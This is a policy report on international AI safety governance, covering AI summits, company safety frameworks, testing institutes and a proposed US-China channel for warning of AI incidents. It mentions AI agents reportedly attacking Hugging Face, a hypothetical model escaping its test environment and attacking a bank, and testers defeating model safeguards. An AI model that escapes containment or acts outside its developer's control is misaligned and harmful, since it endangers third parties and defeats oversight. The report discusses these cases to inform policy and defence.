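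The call does draw on text from another unofficial group. One of its examples, a ban on AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation, closely follows a red line from the scientists' meeting in Beijing, which the organisers cite. In the nuclear example, the influence ran from governments to the campaigners, who cite the agreement between Biden and Xi as a precedent. A dialogue's proposals may therefore resemble a government's policy because the dialogue copied the policy.

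### Participants without power, or under orders

Critics doubt that people without power can accomplish much. On 30 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted two Chinese and two Western scholars at a public meeting in Washington. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that the institute's dean, Xue Lan, proposed "safe zones" where researchers from both countries could work together on safety technology and risk monitoring. A senator can publicise that idea, but opening a safe zone would need the consent of both governments, which control visas, exports and research funding.

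The Pugwash conferences suggest that participants need access to decision-makers more than authority of their own. The Soviet members could not make decisions about missiles, but some knew the people who did. The Brookings fellow Kyle Chan said at a panel in October 2026 that a "green light from the top" in Beijing also makes a difference, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Organisers of unofficial talks therefore have reason to invite people whom officials already trust. For talks on AI, they also need employees of the leading developers, who know what the unreleased models can do.

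But participants with close ties to a government may tell it what it wants to hear, or tell others what it wants them to hear. The Soviet leadership initially hoped to use Pugwash for propaganda, and Western critics accused the scientists of serving Soviet policy. Evangelista and colleagues describe how China controlled its delegation, despite Pugwash's rule that scientists attend as individuals. The United States interfered too. In the early 1960s, the State Department barred some government advisers from private contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

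The conferences could still be useful under state direction. A Soviet scientist and a military official openly disagreed about missile defence at a 1967 conference, which attracted the leadership's attention. Close monitoring may even have helped the argument reach the Kremlin. Western participants in AI dialogues should probably assume that their Chinese counterparts will report back, and choose what they say accordingly. They should also be more cautious about treating a Chinese signature as independent scientific opinion.

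Science does not guarantee agreement either. In the official test-ban talks of 1959, American and Soviet experts "interpreted data along national lines", according to an article published by the American Institute of Physics. Those experts had seismic data to argue about, but James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings panel that arms control is not yet a suitable framework for AI, partly because the data for such negotiations do not exist. Shared tests of AI systems would therefore be a useful product of scientific talks, even if the two sides then disagreed about the results.

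### Leaks, and statements in place of action

Some safety knowledge is also useful to a competitor. A researcher who explains how to test a model's hacking skills may reveal how to improve them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wants American and Chinese experts to discuss how to build test environments that can contain a model. Such environments would make an escape less likely in either country, but they would also let each side test more dangerous models with more confidence and perhaps develop AI faster.

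Participants can limit the risk by starting with published work. Chan suggests "selective sharing", in which the two sides begin with incidents that are already public and share more as trust grows. The Singapore documents are public, so they give intelligence agencies no secret information. There may also be less to leak than before. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmarks after a release in September 2026, compared with 15% earlier in the year. That comparison does little to reassure developers whose strongest models are still secret, and their employees would need clear rules about what they may discuss.

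The last worry is that a statement lets governments appear to act. Khrushchev warned in 1962 that a ban on some nuclear tests would create "a kind of illusion" that the arms race was ending. He was largely right, since underground tests became routine after the 1963 treaty and both superpowers kept improving their weapons. But they also stopped testing in the atmosphere, which spared people a great deal of radioactive fallout. The treaty achieved this because it banned something specific that other countries could detect. A declaration that AI should be safe bans nothing, so governments can sign it without changing what they do.

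## What have the AI summits and the safety institutes achieved?

The declarations that governments have signed at four AI summits since 2023 do not ban anything. Work that began around the summits produced more useful results: companies promised to publish safety frameworks, governments founded institutes to test models, and scientists started a regular international review of the evidence.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul: safety first

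Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The summit's main diplomatic success was getting both the United States and China to sign this statement. But the signatories left each country to choose policies suited to its own circumstances, so none of them had to change a law.

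A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and the leading Western developers in this group, but not China. Four large developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had still not given Britain's new safety institute access for these tests by late April 2024.

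South Korea and Britain led the second summit, in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024. The same ten countries and the EU signed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024). China did not, but it signed the statement at the next summit, in Paris, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). Ministers from a wider group of 27 countries and the EU planned to work out shared thresholds for severe risks before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none.

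The Seoul summit is better known for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, setting out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all" (reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024).

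### Did the companies keep their promises?

Twelve of the 20 signatories to the Seoul commitments had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the Seoul summit, so the commitments can have prompted at most nine of the twelve. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with nothing comparable: Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. IBM and Samsung published related documents that fell short of a framework for severe risks.

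Companies have done less to keep their promise to stop. METR found that nine of the frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. The Seoul wording requires both, but only six companies' frameworks include both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. By July 2026, the first four had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute campaigns for stricter limits, so it is not a neutral source, but the best-documented of these changes supports its account.

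Anthropic rewrote its framework on 24 February 2026, days after the New Delhi summit. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version implied the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, although it had an escape clause in case competitors did less. The new version dropped the pause and turned several of Anthropic's obligations into recommendations for the whole industry. The company argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It also thought the old rules discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger expensive precautions or a halt.

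In return, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to think that an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. METR's *Published company policies* lists a version of the framework from four revisions later.

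Anthropic's argument shows the weakness of the Seoul commitments. All its main American rivals had made the same promise to stop, so in principle it would not have been stopping alone. But nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept that promise, and Anthropic was unwilling to rely on them. The commitments even allow companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, as Anthropic did. Companies may still hold back without a firm promise, as OpenAI says it did in September 2026, but the public can no longer predict when they will.

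The companies that signed the Seoul commitments also promised to assign clear internal responsibility for safety. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

### Paris and New Delhi: investment and access

France called its meeting of 10–11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, while Vice President Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. China and India were among the 61 signatories of a declaration on safe, open and inclusive AI, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address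 national security.

The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was the first in a developing country, and about 300,000 people came. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) put the investment boost at $200 billion. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the summit as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund as endorsers. The United States, China, Russia and Britain all signed. The declaration covers access to computing, training for workers, energy efficiency and AI in science. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". Its short passage on "secure and trusted AI" comes closest to the subject of the Bletchley summit, and it relies on industry-led measures.

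| Summit | Who signed the main declaration | Notable absentees | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None of the leading AI powers | Severe risks from frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 signatories | United States, Britain | Investment and AI in the public interest |
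| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund | None of the leading AI powers | Access and adoption |

The shift is partly due to a change of government in the United States. Kratsios (2026), who led the US delegation in New Delhi, told other governments in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that "we totally reject global governance of AI". He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy, and he offered loans and technical volunteers to countries that buy American technology.

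The wider attendance also mattered, because most of the countries in New Delhi have no frontier developer to regulate and care more about access to AI. Their summit was never likely to produce limits on a handful of companies in two countries. Brookings suggests that the United States may have signed because it is somewhat open to voluntary cooperation. It may equally have signed because the text imposed no obligations. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

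### What a safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain founded the first one around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States, Japan, Singapore and others followed. In a typical test, a developer gives the institute access to a model before release, sometimes with certain safeguards switched off. The institute's staff run capability evaluations and send their findings to the developer, which decides what to fix. Neither the British nor the American institute can block a release.

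The institutes have nonetheless produced information that outsiders would not otherwise have. In December 2025, Britain's institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. This was becoming harder, however. Its experts needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to defeat those of another model released six months later.

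Both governments have since dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would focus on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on national security and foreign models. Testing has continued, and CAISI has since signed agreements with three more developers. Because the US institute survived a change to a hostile government, it is a more solid achievement than any of the four declarations.

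### Testing the same models in ten languages

The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) called for the signatories' institutes to work together. Nine countries and the EU launched an international network in San Francisco that November. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 the network, too, dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

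Its joint tests are meant to check whether institutes in different countries can get comparable results. The first, in 2024, was a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1. For the second, led by Singapore, the members chose two open-weight models, which every institute could run without a developer's permission. They prepared more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts tested whether the models would invade privacy, help with violent or non-violent crime, infringe copyright, or give in to tricks designed to defeat their safeguards. Another language model judged the answers, and people who knew the languages reviewed them.

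The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, so a model that passes a test in English may still be unsafe in Telugu. The reliability of the automatic judge also varied. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts in each of two languages, and the judge detects 90 in the first language but only 60 in the second. The institutes would record harm rates of 9% and 6%, so the model would look safer in the second language even though it was equally dangerous in both. The members concluded that they needed translations suited to each culture and clearer instructions for human reviewers.

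A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents on tasks involving fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. Its organisers again cared more about flaws in the method than about the models' scores. This is useful groundwork, since governments cannot agree on a red line if they measure it differently. But a government can't learn from exercises like these whether the next unreleased frontier model is dangerous.

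### China's counterpart

China presented its own body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), on the sidelines of the Paris summit. It is a coalition of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University, and it uses the university's address and telephone number. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that its main function was to represent China abroad and that it showed few signs of taking on domestic work, such as testing models. Some of its members do test models, including for whether they help users with dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

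CnAISDA's relationship with the government is also ambiguous. Its leaders credibly claim official support and include well-connected people such as the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. The most surprising member is an industrial development centre under the technology ministry that has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues think it may be there to handle administration, or to argue for economic growth among people worried about safety.

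By using a coalition, Beijing avoids choosing one institution to lead on AI safety and places no new duties on Chinese developers. Foreign institutes can now talk to experts who take catastrophic risks seriously, but they still have no partner with a clear mandate to test China's best models and share the results, which a joint exercise would require.

### How scientists write the International AI Safety Report

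The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio chairs it and has final responsibility for the text. More than 30 people write it, and subject experts review the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior scientific advisers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute provides much of the secretariat.

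The writers consider the comments but decide for themselves what to change. Governments have much more control over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries they approve line by line. Because Bengio's team is independent, it can publish findings that a ministry might dislike, but for the same reason no government has endorsed them. China and the EU are among the nominators of the 2026 edition but the United States is not, although several of the writers and advisers work at American universities.

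The report contains no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues say its purpose is to bring together scientific evidence to support informed policymaking, and the panel gives only technical feedback. Leaving out recommendations makes participation easier, because a Chinese nominee can confirm that a risk exists without accepting a European remedy for it. According to Tanner and colleagues, the chairs of the United Nations' scientific panel made the same choice because they thought recommendations would politicise their evidence.

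The report's slow publication is a bigger limitation. Two short updates came out in late 2025 because an annual report was too slow. Even so, within six months of the 2026 edition's publication, the Hugging Face attack had weakened its reassuring judgement on loss of control. Officials can use the report to learn how a danger works, but they need more recent evidence to judge how close it is.

### The Hiroshima reports

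The G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, through the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD added a reporting framework in February 2025. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they identify risks, protect their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. The common questions make companies easier to compare than their safety frameworks do, but the OECD does not check whether the answers are true.

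The G7 updated the framework in May 2026. A month later, G7 leaders met at Évian in France, with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as guests. Tanner and colleagues observe that the leaders' published texts did not mention the framework. The omission does not end the reporting, but companies have little to fear if they stop submitting reports that governments no longer ask for.

Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, wants to build on it. At a New Delhi session summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), he said coordinated transparency and incident reporting were the most important infrastructure to develop now, and thought this could grow into an international centre for responding to AI incidents. Such a centre could pass on only what national authorities collect. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao,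 Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Macron turned to a smaller group on 9 November 2026 with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

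The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, which might have helped Hugging Face in July. They also promised outside testing "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The Seoul commitments had a deadline and more signatories, including Google, Meta and a Chinese developer, but eight of the 20 companies still failed to publish a proper framework. There is little reason to expect more from this pledge.

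Britain plans to use a larger forum, the G20, which it will chair in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

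The G20 has the members that the Paris Call lacks, including the United States, China and India. But it works by consensus, so the United States could block anything resembling the global governance it rejects. Judging by the New Delhi summit, the most likely outcome is that all the major powers sign a non-binding text. A compact could still be useful if it included one specific duty, such as warning other governments within a fixed time when a model escapes.

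Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order looks mistaken. Britain can give its own institute a legal right to test models without the G20's permission, and it would negotiate with more authority if it did so first.

### From voluntary promises to law

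None of these forums has placed a binding duty on a state or a company, but their work has indirectly influenced the law. Williams and Freund point out that the companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules. Evaluators and developers devised the first frameworks in 2023, but the Seoul summit helped make them normal practice, and legislators find it easier to require what most leading companies already do.

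Companies also appear to respond more to the law than to summits. The Future of Life Institute found that five large developers published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European compliance deadlines approached. But the prospect of fines may lead companies to promise less. Anthropic now has a separate document for its legal obligations, so its enforceable goals need not include its most ambitious ones.

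Malaysia led the creation of a safety network for South-East Asia. Its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned in New Delhi that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them. Mistral will be a good test of his point. The French company never published the framework it promised in Seoul. But it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it will have to give the AI Office a framework for any model in the AI Act's most capable class. The Commission can now fine it for breaking the Act.

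## What have the United States and China agreed on AI safety?

The United States and China both signed the summit declarations at Bletchley Park and New Delhi, which required almost nothing of them. Their direct talks have led to a few promises that are more specific. The two governments have said that humans should control certain military decisions, opened a dialogue on AI, and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. None of these commitments is a treaty, and neither government has published rules for carrying them out.

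### Geneva and the nuclear statement

In November 2023 the two governments agreed to hold official talks on AI, but their officials met only once, in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that the conversation drifted to politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the channel did not outlast the Biden administration mainly because, on the American side, diplomats and National Security Council staff ran it rather than agencies able to test frontier models.

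The two sides also wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated them partly as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country's policy depended on the other's. Each already thought the restraint wise, and the diplomats negotiated only when and how to announce it. As a result, the two governments gave up little by making the statement and have little incentive to go back on it.

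The statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could order a nuclear strike because an AI system had mistaken a flock of birds for missiles, and the order would still be consistent with the statement. A ban on all AI in nuclear command systems would prevent this, but a commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy calls such a ban unrealistic and says the two sides should look for red lines that both can accept. One could be a rule that no leader receives a warning of an attack based solely on an AI system's output.

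### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Official talks restarted after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos could find unknown software flaws. Anthropic gave early access to organisations that would use the model for defence, none of them Chinese, and refused a request from a Chinese think tank. At their Beijing summit in May, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to open a dialogue on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

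The first talks took place in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. As of the next day, Beijing had not said whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

During Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical and only a few sentences long. But the American text calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese text calls it AI, although the White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A week later,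 *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something Washington was going to propose, so the leaders had evidently agreed on little more than that it should exist.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) adds that each country would use the channel to alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models.

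After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This pledge covers much more than nuclear weapons but is also much vaguer. An officer who approves a hundred targets in ten minutes would count as involved, and it is unclear whether a cyberattack counts as a major operation. Nine days later, neither side had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

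The September announcements promised another round of the dialogue in November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. They may count the leaders' conversation at the Shenzhen summit as the November round, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. In that case, the military pledge is the round's main result. China's commerce ministry regards the New York talks as the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), but AI was one subject in a round of trade negotiations. The two countries have not held a publicly confirmed meeting devoted to AI alone since Geneva. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

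### How a warning would work

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, thinks the channel would need named contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Neither government has published any of these. Suppose that Heron, the invented model from the earlier example, escapes from Northlight's test environment on a Friday night and copies of it start attacking a Chinese bank.

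Northlight first has to notice the incident and tell Washington. No federal AI rule requires it to tell Washington, and California's law normally gives companies 15 days to report to a state office. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face, days later. If the victim had been in Shanghai, the US government might have had nothing to send China until then.

An official then has to decide whether the escape is serious enough to report. The two countries could list facts that an official can check quickly, such as whether a model is running outside its developer's control or has entered a computer system in the other country. These would be a better test than "a threat to national security", because nobody yet knows how much damage the copies will do. A short list would leave out some near misses, but a long one would produce so many alerts that the recipients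 might stop paying attention.

Each side also needs someone to make the call, and Asia Society explains why choosing them is difficult. Bessent leads the American talks, but his staff is small and the Treasury has little experience with AI. CAISI, the US body that tests frontier models, has the expertise but cannot give developers orders. The NSA has more authority, but Chinese officials would be wary of an agency that spies on them. China has no body with a clear mandate to evaluate frontier models, and several ministries have a claim to the job. Each government needs an office that answers at any hour and can reach both a company's engineers and its own leaders.

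The message could be short. Washington would say the attack was an accident, list the internet addresses the copies were using, and explain what Northlight was doing to stop them. It would not have to reveal how Heron worked. The Chinese authorities could then block the traffic and report which systems were affected, and the two offices would stay in contact until they had found all the copies.

Beijing would also have to believe the message. Suppose Beijing initially thinks the attack is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate. It expects Washington to send a warning after 90% of accidents, and to send a false one after 30% of deliberate attacks to pass them off as accidents. If a warning arrives, the probability of an accident rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If none arrives, it falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%.

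But if American developers notice only half of their accidents in time, the US government can warn China about only 45% of them. When no warning arrives, the probability that the incident was an accident is then 0.55/(0.55 + 0.7), or 44%. A Chinese government that assumed the Americans knew about all their accidents would be far too confident that it was under attack. The channel could therefore make a crisis worse unless developers monitor their models well. Letting the victim use the channel to ask whether the other country was the source would also help.

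### Lessons from the Cold War

Some agreements are closer to what the AI channel is supposed to do than the obvious comparison, the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis.

| Arrangement | What triggers contact | Who makes contact | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | An emergency, as either leader judges it | Heads of government | Nothing specified |
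| US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | An unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation | The two governments, by hotline if urgent | The weapon's owner tries to make it harmless |
| US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, 1972 | Collisions and other dangerous encounters | Navies, through their attachés | A yearly review |
| International convention on nuclear accidents, 1986 | A radioactive release that may cross a border | National authorities | Details of the accident's time, place and nature |
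| US-China AI channel, agreed 2026 | A serious AI incident, not yet defined | Not announced | Not announced |

The 1971 agreement is probably the best model for an AI channel. It specifies the kind of event that requires a warning and obliges the state responsible to deal with the danger. An AI version would oblige each government to help shut down an escaped model that one of its developers had trained. The naval agreement adds regular meetings where professionals review what went wrong. These meetings keep a channel in use between emergencies, so the people on each end already know each other when an emergency happens.

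An AI channel would depend on private companies to report accidents, unlike the three US-Soviet agreements. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the lack of private-sector involvement is a key gap in the AI proposal. The 1986 convention comes closer to solving this problem, because a state has to report an accident at a nuclear plant even if a company runs it. The convention followed the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union acknowledged only after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Governments could require companies to report AI incidents without waiting for a comparable disaster.

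The record of crisis calls between Washington and Beijing is poor. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI channel would work better if it connected technical staff who exchanged routine messages. An engineer who needs a list of hostile addresses has good reason to answer, even when a leader might refuse a call to show anger. Trump and Xi also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

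### Chips, rented computers and copied models

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, to slow Chinese progress in AI and keep the chips from the Chinese military. In November 2026, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy was the H200, which required a licence. Bessent said they had ordered few H200s because China was building its own supply.

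Chinese developers could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that the developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this overseas access entirely. The United States is therefore trying to slow China's AI development, although it refuses to slow its own.

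In New York, the American negotiators kept chip controls out of the talks, although Stanciuc describes those controls as the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. MacCarthy and Schonander think this separation is right. If Washington could trade chips for restraint, each safety measure would become a bargaining chip, and neither side would take precautions that it ought to take anyway. The separation has worked so far: Xi still called for cooperation on AI risks three days after the Commerce Department announced the new restrictions. But it also means that China gains little from the talks except safety, so Washington should not expect it to make large concessions.

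US export controls on chips could also discourage China from reporting incidents. If a Chinese model escaped from a data centre in a third country, and the data centre's chips lacked the required licence, warning Washington would reveal where the developer got its computing power. The developer might then lose access to it. The United States could promise not to use incident reports to enforce export controls, much as some aviation regulators protect pilots who report their own mistakes, but members of Congress who want stricter controls would probably object.

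The US government has applied export controls to models as well as chips. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew the model from the public. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but, as of mid-July, still limited the latest Mythos to approved American users. Chinese testers therefore could not examine the strongest American models even if the dialogue produced a common testing method. MacCarthy and Schonander advise against raising the subject because sharing those models with China would be politically impossible in Washington.

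The dispute over copying concerns distillation, or training a model on a better one's outputs. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. One of the agencies was the NSA, which is now harder to present as a neutral contact for emergencies. The dispute also makes it more important to define an incident precisely. If copying counted as one, the United States could fill the channel with complaints, and China might start to ignore it.

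### What each government wants

Bessent has consistently put the American lead first. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). He wants the talks to keep powerful models away from criminals and prevent misunderstandings without slowing American companies. Trump has been less interested in cooperation. When he agreed to the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails, and a week later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. In Shenzhen he spoke against global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

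Xi has spoken more directly about loss of control. In Shenzhen he said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He had made a similar point in Washington in September. China used much the same words before the current talks, in its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, and in January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that a driver without reliable brakes cannot accelerate with confidence.

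These statements make it easier for Chinese officials to discuss AI safety, but China has not made them binding on its developers. The phrase "human control" is also easy to agree on because Beijing could apply it to a model that obeys its developer or to one that never says anything the Communist Party dislikes.

Some Americans doubt that Beijing would use the talks in good faith. They argue that if the Chinese government tolerates the copying of American models, it will also exploit what it learns about how those models fail. Bessent himself says the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead. Others think the current plan is too limited. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some limits on Chinese development in return for modest limits on American capabilities.

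Chinese sceptics suspect that safety is a pretext for holding their country back. George Chen, of the American advisory firm The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China regards Washington's "zero sum" attitude as the main problem. The chip rule supports this suspicion. So would any American demand that Chinese companies stop publishing their models' weights, since open-weight models are central to China's strategy for spreading its technology.

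Both groups have good reasons for distrust, but these are stronger reasons against a limit on development than against a warning system. As Sun notes, a notification channel requires only that the two sides recognise a shared vulnerability. If China ignored a warning about an escaped American model, the United States would be no worse off than if it had never sent one. If one side broke a mutual limit on capability, the other could lose its lead. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Harjani's more modest doubt, that the channel may exist but go unused, is harder to answer.

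### What they could discuss without helping each other compete

Definitions are the safest place to start, since agreeing on them would not help anyone train a better model. Before the September talks, industry analyst Paul Triolo expected the two sides to begin with basic terms, such as what makes a model "frontier" (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Officials could also agree on a scale for incident severity and rehearse a call using an invented case, which would not help anyone train a better model either.

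Neither government wants a terrorist group to get biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and Asia Society thinks the misuse of AI to build them may be the most tractable subject for technical exchange. The US nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for help with nuclear and radiological weapons since April 2024, in a top-secret setting. The agency and Anthropic have also built filters to block dangerous requests, and are sharing the method with other American developers. The United States and China would have to keep their test questions secret, because a weapon designer could learn from a good set which problems matter. They could still compare how they check that a filter works, how many attempts they allow an attacker, and how they screen orders for synthetic DNA.

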